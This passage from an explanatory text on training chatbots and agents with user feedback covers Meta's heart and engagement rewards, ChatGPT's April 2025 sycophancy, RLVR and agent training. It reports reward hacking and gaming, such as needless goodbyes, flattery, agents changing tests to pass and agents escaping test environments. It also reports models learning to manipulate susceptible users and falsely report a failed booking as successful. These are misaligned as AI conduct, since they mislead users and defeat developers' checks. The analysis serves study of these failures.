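Resampling doesn't solve the other problem with single clicks, that each comes from a different conversation. Han and colleagues studied this with an existing dataset of comparisons. They kept one reply from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on the separate labels. The model predicted which of two replies people preferred with an accuracy only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the pairs. But as in the tests of KTO, the labels came from comparisons, not real clicks.

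### What the hearts bought

The researchers started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained three versions with different rewards. All three used a helpfulness reward model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3, both trained on comparisons by paid annotators. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. At each step the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Training included a KL penalty and ran for about 10,000 steps.

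Meta then ran an *A/B test*, assigning users at random to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the heart model's average prediction | – | +18% | +33% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
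| Unsafe replies to prompts designed to elicit them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts received more of them. The aggressive version's gain is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval is about 1% to 19%, and even that is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. In both cases the heart model's average prediction rose by more than the actual rate of hearts, as expected when a chatbot trains against a learned reward.

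Han and colleagues report that the moderate version scored 4% lower than the baseline on helpfulness and the aggressive version 16% lower. These percentages mean little because a score trained on comparisons has no natural zero, but the differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 means they would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time.

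Some of this loss may come from less training on helpfulness rather than from a conflict between helpfulness and hearts, which Han and colleagues found were generally positively correlated. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and all of them shared a fixed amount of training. If that training was divided in proportion to the weights, helpfulness received 70% of it in the baseline and 54% in the aggressive version. Hearts conflict more clearly with safety, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The researchers had little success filtering such cases out of the heart model's training data and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

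### "Bye! Sending love!"

Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

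The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" almost quadrupled in the aggressive version. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline.

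A farewell is often a sign that a conversation went well. The heart model learned from records of what people clicked, which didn't show whether the farewell had helped make the conversation good or only came at the end of a good one. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded when the user is leaving but not when they have just arrived.

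The goodbyes are the most visible fault, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. It is harder to say whether the warmer tone is an improvement, because a user who gives a heart to a cheerful reply may prefer cheerful replies, or may have received a worse answer in a friendlier tone.

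### Characters built for engagement

Meta took a more cautious approach with the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters. Meta released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025.

The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. *Breadth* is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the characters. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. A version that attracts many casual users can raise breadth while lowering depth, so the two have to be read together. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight public versions raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Some of the gain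 came from changes other than training on conversations, such as letting characters produce pictures on request, which added 1.7% to breadth.

The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. The team also trained one model to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, and another to predict whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. In a small study, both models' rankings of versions mostly matched those of the annotators' reward model. But Nie and colleagues had found four biases, so they judged the two models unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

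A user who asks for help with a trip may get a question about dates and budget, answer it without rating it, and give a thumbs-up to the finished plan. The thumbs model then learns to prefer long answers over useful questions. Games that score only at the end of a run pose the same credit-assignment problem, but here the designers gave all the credit to the last action.

Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. A model trained on these clicks rewards pleasantries, as Meta's heart model did. Nie and colleagues link this bias to the flattery OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

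The ratio of positive to negative clicks varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can therefore predict clicks well from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply, as with the birthday poems and tax explanations.

The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, so a reply scored well when the user was already happy.

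Biases from the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood affect every candidate reply to a prompt equally, so the chatbot learns little from them. Late clicks and closing clicks do more harm because they favor the wrong reply. A chatbot trained on them would stop asking questions and start saying goodbye, as Meta's RLUF versions did.

### Version 12

The twelfth version was the only public one that failed. In its A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%, although the model had scored unusually well on one of the team's measures.

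Before each release, the team calculated how often two reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. One model was trained on conversations from the public and the other on conversations with Meta's staff and contractors. For successful versions, the rate from the public model was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12 it was 70.7%, while the rate from the internal model fell to 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the public model. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team later reduced it by changing its guidelines for annotators and its training data.

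They then decided that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They also treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. The next three versions stayed under the limit and raised engagement again. The ceiling is a sensible precaution, but the exact number is based on eight public versions and one failure, and the team changed other things at the same time. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, since version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

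Version 12 is better evidence of over-optimisation than of a flaw specific to clicks. The two reward models whose scores diverged were trained on annotators' comparisons, and Nie and colleagues don't say how much the click models contributed to this version's training. They do cite its failure as one reason for keeping click models out of reinforcement learning.

### Fresh prompts and stale judgements

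The team also tested whether the source of the prompts matters by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better in depth and 1.6% better in breadth. A prompt includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so old prompts trained the model to continue conversations it would no longer have.

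The annotators' judgements also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024 predicted comparisons from that batch with 72.5% accuracy. Its accuracy on the October, November and December batches was between 56% and 58%, not far above guessing. Adding the October comparisons to its training data raised its accuracy on October's batch to 72.1% but left it at about 56% on the two later ones. CartPole's reward doesn't need this kind of updating, because the rule for when the pole has fallen stays the same.

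Some unwanted patterns did not come from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the prompts, because a language model tends to imitate the style of the conversation so far. They now remove such patterns from the training prompts and also watch for them in the reward.

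### Does more engagement help the user?

Engagement is a reasonable measure for a character meant to entertain, because people leave when they find a story dull or a character inconsistent. Some of the team's other results also suggest that the models improved. The share of replies that broke the instructions for a character fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Over the project, the models lectured users less and refused fewer harmless requests.

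But people also spend time on things that do them no good. The flattering chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues would probably score well on engagement, since participants said they were more likely to return to it. *CharacterFlywheel* refers to social connection and well-being, but its tests measured use, adherence to instructions, refusals, style and performance on standard benchmarks. None measured whether users thought, some weeks later, that the conversations had been good for them.

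Whether a conversation is likely to continue is also an ambiguous measure of a reply's quality. Someone who asked why their bread did not rise may leave because the answer was clear, or write again because it was not. The continuation model would score the unclear answer higher. Hearts have the opposite fault because they reward replies that close the conversation. Two signals from the same company can therefore push a chatbot both to end conversations too early and to prolong them, and neither records whether the user got what they came for.

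Engagement also has commercial value to Meta, whether or not it benefits users. An A/B test of breadth and depth can't show whether people stay longer because the characters are better company, which benefits both Meta and its users, or because they are lonely and the character keeps prolonging the conversation, in which case only Meta clearly benefits.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

OpenAI's case involved actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and a far larger audience. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when the company released an update to GPT-4o, then its default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

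The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

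Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A hypothetical example shows how such changes can still increase flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward adds 0.25 points to the flattering reply and another change adds 0.2. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.15 or 0.2 points. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.05 points higher, so training makes it more common.

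OpenAI's account suggests that thumbs feedback was probably one of several causes that together made ChatGPT sycophantic, though the case is often told as if thumbs were the cause. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment". It has not published the evidence needed to say how much the thumbs contributed, such as an *ablation*, an experiment that trains the model again with one change left out.

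### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI ran several checks before a release, and most gave good results. Its offline tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, but none of the offline tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a chatbot that tells well-meaning users what they want to hear would pass them.

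OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and how much people use the product. Because the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, good ratings were to be expected whether or not the replies had improved, so they couldn't reveal a fault in the reward. The researchers who trained a robot to do backflips could check the result by watching it land, but OpenAI's test had no comparable check.

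Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of these impressions and released the update because users had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

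In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the fuller account, it added changes to its release process. Behaviour and personality problems could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good, expert testers' impressions would count for more, and OpenAI would test for sycophancy before each release. Volunteers might also try some models early. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

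Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy broadly, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting evaluators' quirks without improving the replies. Meta's misplaced goodbyes would fit that description, as ChatGPT's flattery does. The goodbyes were easier to catch because a program could count them and they looked absurd to anyone who read them, whereas flattery can look like a good answer to the person receiving it.

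### Where sycophancy stood in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained its next major model to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In OpenAI's own tests on a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In the company's early tests with real users, sycophantic replies from the standard model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

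The figures from real conversations are more informative than the fixed test results. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on a fixed test that uses a similar score, even if it has only learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the score detects. This is less of a problem for the figures from real conversations, but it still applies because OpenAI decided what to count as sycophantic.

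In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, to improve how it treats people in distress. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped and that, by the company's own figures, replies falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common.

Some outside evidence supports this. A study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 behaved much more safely than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies concern vulnerable users and serious harm more than everyday flattery, on which opinions still differ. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports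 that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, though a journalist's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends reports at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly connected with the model, and at least seven suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, though it cautions that these links don't establish the cause. These cases are also weak evidence about the effects of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because the April update was in general use for only a few days, while other versions of GPT-4o were available for much longer.

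### Reward, filter or alarm

A company can use the same clicks in three ways, which differ mainly in how strongly training optimizes for them. The optimization is strongest when clicks serve as a *reward* that guides every training update, as they did in both RLUF and OpenAI's update. RLUF shows that this strength can be adjusted. With a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw more frequent goodbyes but none of the repetitive ones that appeared at 0.3.

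Clicks can serve as a *filter* that helps decide which examples go into the training data. For its characters, Meta had language models write several replies to each prompt and kept the best one if its score was high enough. It then trained the next version to imitate the kept replies. The ranking used the thumbs and continuation models along with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. A filter can only choose among replies that existing models already write. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, picking the best of four replies shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of only about 0.64.

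RLUF also picked the best of four replies, so selection alone doesn't make a filter safer than a reward. RLUF repeated the choice over thousands of steps as the chatbot changed, while Meta built the filtered data for its characters once per version and combined the click models with other scores. A filter that discards every reply below a fixed score can also overrepresent the kinds of conversation that attract more clicks, because their replies pass more easily. Nie and colleagues had a related problem with their main reward model when they chose training prompts by the average score of their replies. Role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times too often, so the team instead selected prompts whose replies varied widely in score.

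A company can use clicks as an *alarm* that a new version may be worse, without training the chatbot on them. Han and colleagues used their heart model to score replies to 10,000 fixed prompts from ten earlier versions, none of them trained on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of A/B tests. Waiting for real hearts is much slower. With one heart per thousand replies and a million replies from each version, a difference in hearts of less than about 9% could easily be chance.

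Using reactions as an alarm is the safest of these uses, because the chatbot isn't trained to avoid setting it off. The team can still weaken the alarm by repeatedly choosing releases for their scores, which selects for the same thing as training but more slowly. A sudden rise in thumbs-down is a good reason to look for a fault, but a rise in thumbs-up doesn't rule one out, because replies can become more pleasant and less honest at the same time.

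## Conversations, checkable tasks and agents

A user often answers a chatbot's reply with another message, which depends on what the chatbot said. Training on single replies ignores this, which keeps the environment trivial. Training on whole conversations, or on tasks that require tools, gives the model an environment to learn about. When a program can check the answers to a problem, it can also compute the reward, as in classical reinforcement learning on games such as Go.

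### Questions that earn a poor rating

In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for a Python function that splits a text file into tokens. An ordinary model immediately wrote a function that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user corrected the model, but its final program still failed. A model trained on whole conversations first asked what the user wanted, and its final program passed every test.

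A language model that judged only the first replies for helpfulness preferred the immediate program to the question. Meta's thumbs model had a similar bias towards long answers over useful questions. Wu and colleagues therefore reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply and *f* is the rest of the conversation, the reward is

MR(m | h) = E[R(h, m, f)],

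which is the average value of the whole conversation over the ways it might continue. It resembles Q, the quantity that DQN estimates for a joystick action, because both include what happens after the action. R combines success at the task, a deduction of at most 1 for the amount of text, and a score from 0 to 1 from a language model that judges how well the assistant engaged the user.

The average requires several continuations from the same point, but a real user continues a conversation only once. Wu and colleagues therefore simulated the user with a language model, which they gave a goal and told to act like a person pursuing it. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

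They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The table compares their online DPO version with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to a target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming, share of tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
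| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise these gains as an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two baselines, but the absolute gains are only 1.8 to 4 points. The results with people are more persuasive. In a study of 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

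The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate reading comprehension test, it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original.

### Simulated users who are too cooperative

A simulated user is a simulator in the classical sense, and it can differ from real people just as a simulated robot hand differs from a real one. A language model told to play a user tends to write clear, cooperative and predictable messages, while real people leave things out, change direction and get annoyed. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences matter. They describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines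 the next state.

The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to act as the user, and another was the same model after further training on messages that people had written to chatbots. The simulated user had a goal that was hidden from the assistant, much as part of the map was hidden from OpenAI Five. Conversations lasted up to five exchanges, and two language models scored each one when it ended.

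The table gives the average scores out of 100 when the researchers paired each assistant with different simulated users.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Realistic simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second realistic simulator, from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

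The first assistant seemed to have improved by 20 points when judged only with the simulator it had trained with. But when 283 people compared two assistants' replies side by side on writing tasks, it beat the untrained assistant in only 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the realistic simulator won 58.1%.

More varied role-players helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues gave the role-player real opening messages and a range of personalities, such as impatience, much like the domain randomisation used for the Rubik's-cube hand. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the plain role-player and 68.4% for the realistic simulator. Using a larger language model for the realistic simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%, but doing the same for the role-player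 brought no clear gain. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who also used a role-player as the simulated user but whose assistant did please people. The studies differ in the models, the rewards and how participants gave their opinions, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Wu and colleagues rewarded success at the task, which may have limited how much the assistant could gain from an unrealistic user. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between their two main assistants on mathematics and programming, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

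### Influencing the judge

In CartPole, the agent can move the cart but can't change the rule that awards a point for each step. A chatbot's user supplies both the next message and the rating, and a reply can change the user's beliefs or mood before they rate it. The chatbot can therefore earn reward by influencing the user, even when its help was poor.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to do this. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained to behave safely, learned from the ratings with KTO, then talked to more simulated users, and so on until its reward stopped rising. The conversations covered four situations:

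- A user confides in a chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use.
- A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users to give in to temptation, agreed with extreme political views and left out the risks of harmful choices. After a failed booking, it often told the user the booking had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

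Not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the first situation with a small share of susceptible users and a majority who preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage drug use by those users and behaved well with the rest.

A calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while sensible advice earns 0. A model that can't tell users apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 by encouraging everyone, so sensible advice is better. A model that can recognise the 2% averages 0.02 by encouraging only them, slightly more than the 0 it would get by giving everyone sensible advice. A smaller share would reduce the gain and probably slow the learning, but wouldn't change which policy earns the most.

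Such behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen conversations include none of them. In experiments with this proportion, the trained model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding existing safety data to the training improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also used a second language model to discard conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of their trips, which the second model did not flag as harmful.

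The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show how training responds to susceptible users but not how many such users exist. The researchers acknowledge that the setup in which users consider trying something harmful is unrealistic. The conversations had only one or two turns. In exploratory experiments with up to ten turns, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, so there is no evidence here that the model learned to persuade users gradually over a long conversation.

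A model trained on paid raters' judgements has less opportunity to target individuals, because it usually has no information about the rater. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, as Wen and colleagues found. Users reveal more about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations has even more information to adapt to. This information can make its personal advice more useful, but it can also help the chatbot identify which users it can mislead.

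### A program as the judge

On some problems, neither the user nor a rater needs to supply the reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an account of how they trained a family of open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. They kept the usual KL-penalised objective from RLHF but replaced the reward model with a program that checks the reply:

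v(x, y) = 10 if reply *y* answers prompt *x* correctly, and 0 otherwise.

Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts. Some were mathematics problems with known answers, and others gave instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. For school mathematics, the program compared the last number in the reply with the correct answer. Such a check is exact, but someone has to design it. On a set of harder problems, they found that a more flexible way of finding the answer in the text sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points.

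This training began after the model had learned from comparisons through DPO, and its effects were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder problems. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on the harder problems and nothing on school mathematics, where it already scored 93.5%.

Adding a reward model's score to the program's verdict made the results worse, but over-optimisation was still possible without the reward model. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the models usually moved further from the reference model and their average score across all tests fell. Correct mathematics answers were still correct, but the reward didn't protect abilities it didn't measure.

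### Five million replies without a rater

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating good answers. Its reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing it with a known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

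Training lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 16 replies per question, so the program scored about 5.3 million replies, some tens of thousands of tokens long. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The replies also grew longer as the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it directly for doing so.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. The computed reward it used instead still had a weakness, because it did not penalize R1-Zero's reasoning for being hard to read and sometimes mixing English with Chinese, as long as the answer was right. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

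R1 went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first mainly on checkable problems and the second on a mix of checkable problems and ordinary requests. Reward models scored the replies to ordinary requests for helpfulness and safety. The table shows R1's scores before and after each round on AIME and on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares replies to everyday requests with those of another chatbot.

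| Round of reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly checkable problems | 59.0 to 74.0 | 50.1 to 55.8 |
| Checkable problems and ordinary requests | 78.1 to 79.8 | 62.1 to 87.6 |

Each round mostly improved what its new rewards measured. The second result needs some caution because the helpfulness reward model was trained on a language model's judgments rather than people's. DeepSeek collected those judgments with a prompt format from Arena-Hard, a test similar to AlpacaEval. The scores show that R1 learned to produce answers that automated judges rated highly, but people may not have seen an equally large improvement.

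DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. It says a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. A program can check that a birthday poem has eight lines, but not whether the poem is good. Even in mathematics, a program that checks only the final answer will reward a lucky guess as much as a sound proof.

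RLVR thus combines a classical kind of reward with the simple environment of RLHF, since an episode is still one prompt and one reply. The model must search for a correct solution, as an Atari agent must search for the key, but it does not have to learn unfamiliar physics.

### Checklists and model judges

Researchers have tried to extend checkable rewards to other tasks with *rubrics*, written criteria that a language model uses to score a reply. For the question about bread that didn't rise, the criteria might be that the reply mentions the water temperature, explains how to test the yeast, and avoids blaming an ingredient the user never mentioned. A reply that meets two of the three criteria could get a reward of 2/3.

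Breaking a broad question into narrow ones should make the judge's work easier and its mistakes easier to find. WildBench uses checklists of narrow questions, with an average of 11.4 items written for each conversation, and its results correlate closely with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. That is good evidence for using checklists to compare models, but a chatbot trained directly on a checklist could learn to satisfy its items without becoming more useful. For example, a reply might mention the yeast test in a sentence too confused to follow.

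Suh and colleagues used a rubric as a training reward, with two judges each scoring the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Because an assistant can learn to exploit a particular judge, the researchers evaluated the results with three different language models on WildBench and with human participants. Human participants were needed, for example, to check the assistant trained with the role-player, whose scores from the training judges had risen sharply.

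Model judges also have biases unrelated to the rubric. When DeepSeek collected comparisons for R1's helpfulness reward, it asked the judge about each pair four times and randomly changed the order of the replies, because judges can favour whichever reply comes first. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and kept preferred and rejected replies similar in length overall. These precautions remove only known biases.

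A rubric is therefore closer to a rater's written guidelines than to the rules of Go. The designer sets the criteria for a good reply in advance, and a language model interprets them millions of times. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring people, but its errors may be more consistent than theirs and so easier for a policy to exploit.

### Agents with files and tools

Transitions are no longer trivial when the model can open files, run commands or use websites. Developers call such a system an *agent*. If it runs a command to list the files in a folder, the next state includes the command's output, which the model may be unable to predict.

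An environment for training agents needs a starting situation, a set of tools, a task and a way to judge success. For a programming task, the starting situation might be a copy of a company's code that contains a bug. The agent can read and edit files and run the program, and a test suite checks whether it has fixed the bug. The table shows the main kinds of environment supported by OpenClaw-RL, a system for training agents (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

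| Kind of agent | What it works with | What it receives after an action |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | An isolated computer | Printed output and error messages |
| Screen | Windows, buttons and menus | The changed screen |
| Software engineering | A body of code and its tests | Test results and changes to the code |
| Tool calls | Functions it can call | Returned values or errors |

The training algorithm can stay the same, because the update needs no equations for the environment. The main difficulty is running the environment. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and each attempt changes the files, so each needs its own fresh copy. Wang and colleagues trained their command-line agent on 16 tasks at a time, with eight attempts at each, and ran 128 environments in parallel. The screen and software agents used 64. A reset must also restore everything the agent might have changed,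 which is simple for a folder of files but impossible for an email it has actually sent.

Checking each attempt can also take a long time. DeepSeek expected that environments for tool use would not be hard to build, but it said in its report on R1 that slow evaluation had kept it from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering. If each attempt required a five-minute run of a test suite, one machine would take about 50 years to judge as many attempts as R1-Zero made. Dividing the work among a thousand machines would reduce this to less than three weeks, but running them would cost money.

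Agents that operate a screen are particularly awkward to develop. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ClawGUI, a framework that combines training environments, standard tests and use on real devices. Developers have rarely brought these together in one system. The environment must also keep the agent from getting out, and in several incidents in 2026, agents got out of the environments meant to test them.

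### Passing the tests

A programming test can reward the wrong program. Suppose a function should sort any list of numbers, but its tests try only three lists. A program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers will pass without being able to sort any others. An agent that can edit files may find it easier to change the tests. The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used for programs had the same weakness.

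Training reinforces cheating most strongly when the agent can't yet solve the task honestly. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Seven attempts fail honestly, and one passes by changing the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the group average is 1/8, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest failure has −0.125. If four of the honest attempts had succeeded, the average would be 5/8 and the cheating attempt's advantage only +0.375.

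Developers can keep some tests hidden, check the program on fresh inputs and prevent the agent from editing the files used to grade its work. Each of these safeguards makes the environment harder to build. They also don't cover qualities that no test measures, such as whether another programmer can understand the code.

CoastRunners had a similar problem, but an agent that can write programs has far more ways to exploit a flaw than one that can only steer a boat. Designers can't expect to anticipate all of them.

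### Judging each step

An agent that works for 20 or 30 steps and then fails a test gets little information about where it went wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model score each action several times, given what happened next. Each score is +1 for a good action, −1 for a bad one and 0 if it is unclear. The training reward for a step is the average score plus the result of the whole task.

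This raised the tool-call agent's final accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 and the screen agent's from 0.31 to 0.33. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, an article on an earlier version of the work, reports a larger gain for tool calls, from 0.17 to 0.30. The screen agent was tested on tasks from its training set, so its result doesn't show that it could handle new ones.

Lambert and colleagues found the opposite when they added a reward model's score to the result of a program's check. One likely reason is that their models wrote single replies, for which the correctness of the answer was already a useful signal. A long task has more steps to assign credit to, and the judge in OpenClaw-RL has access to evidence such as an error message.

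However, the combined reward gives the judge considerable influence. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a step the judge rates +1 in a failed attempt gets the same reward as a step it rates 0 in a successful one. The combined reward also lacks the guarantee that Ng, Harada and Russell proved for their form of reward shaping, so it could change which behaviour gets the most reward.

### Learning from what the user says next

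OpenClaw-RL applies the same method to users. It is named after OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, but its researchers work independently of that project. When a user replies "that worked", the judge can label the agent's last action +1. If the user asks for the same thing again, the judge can label it −1. These labels resemble a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but don't require a click, and they can cover far more replies than the one in a thousand that received a heart on Meta AI.

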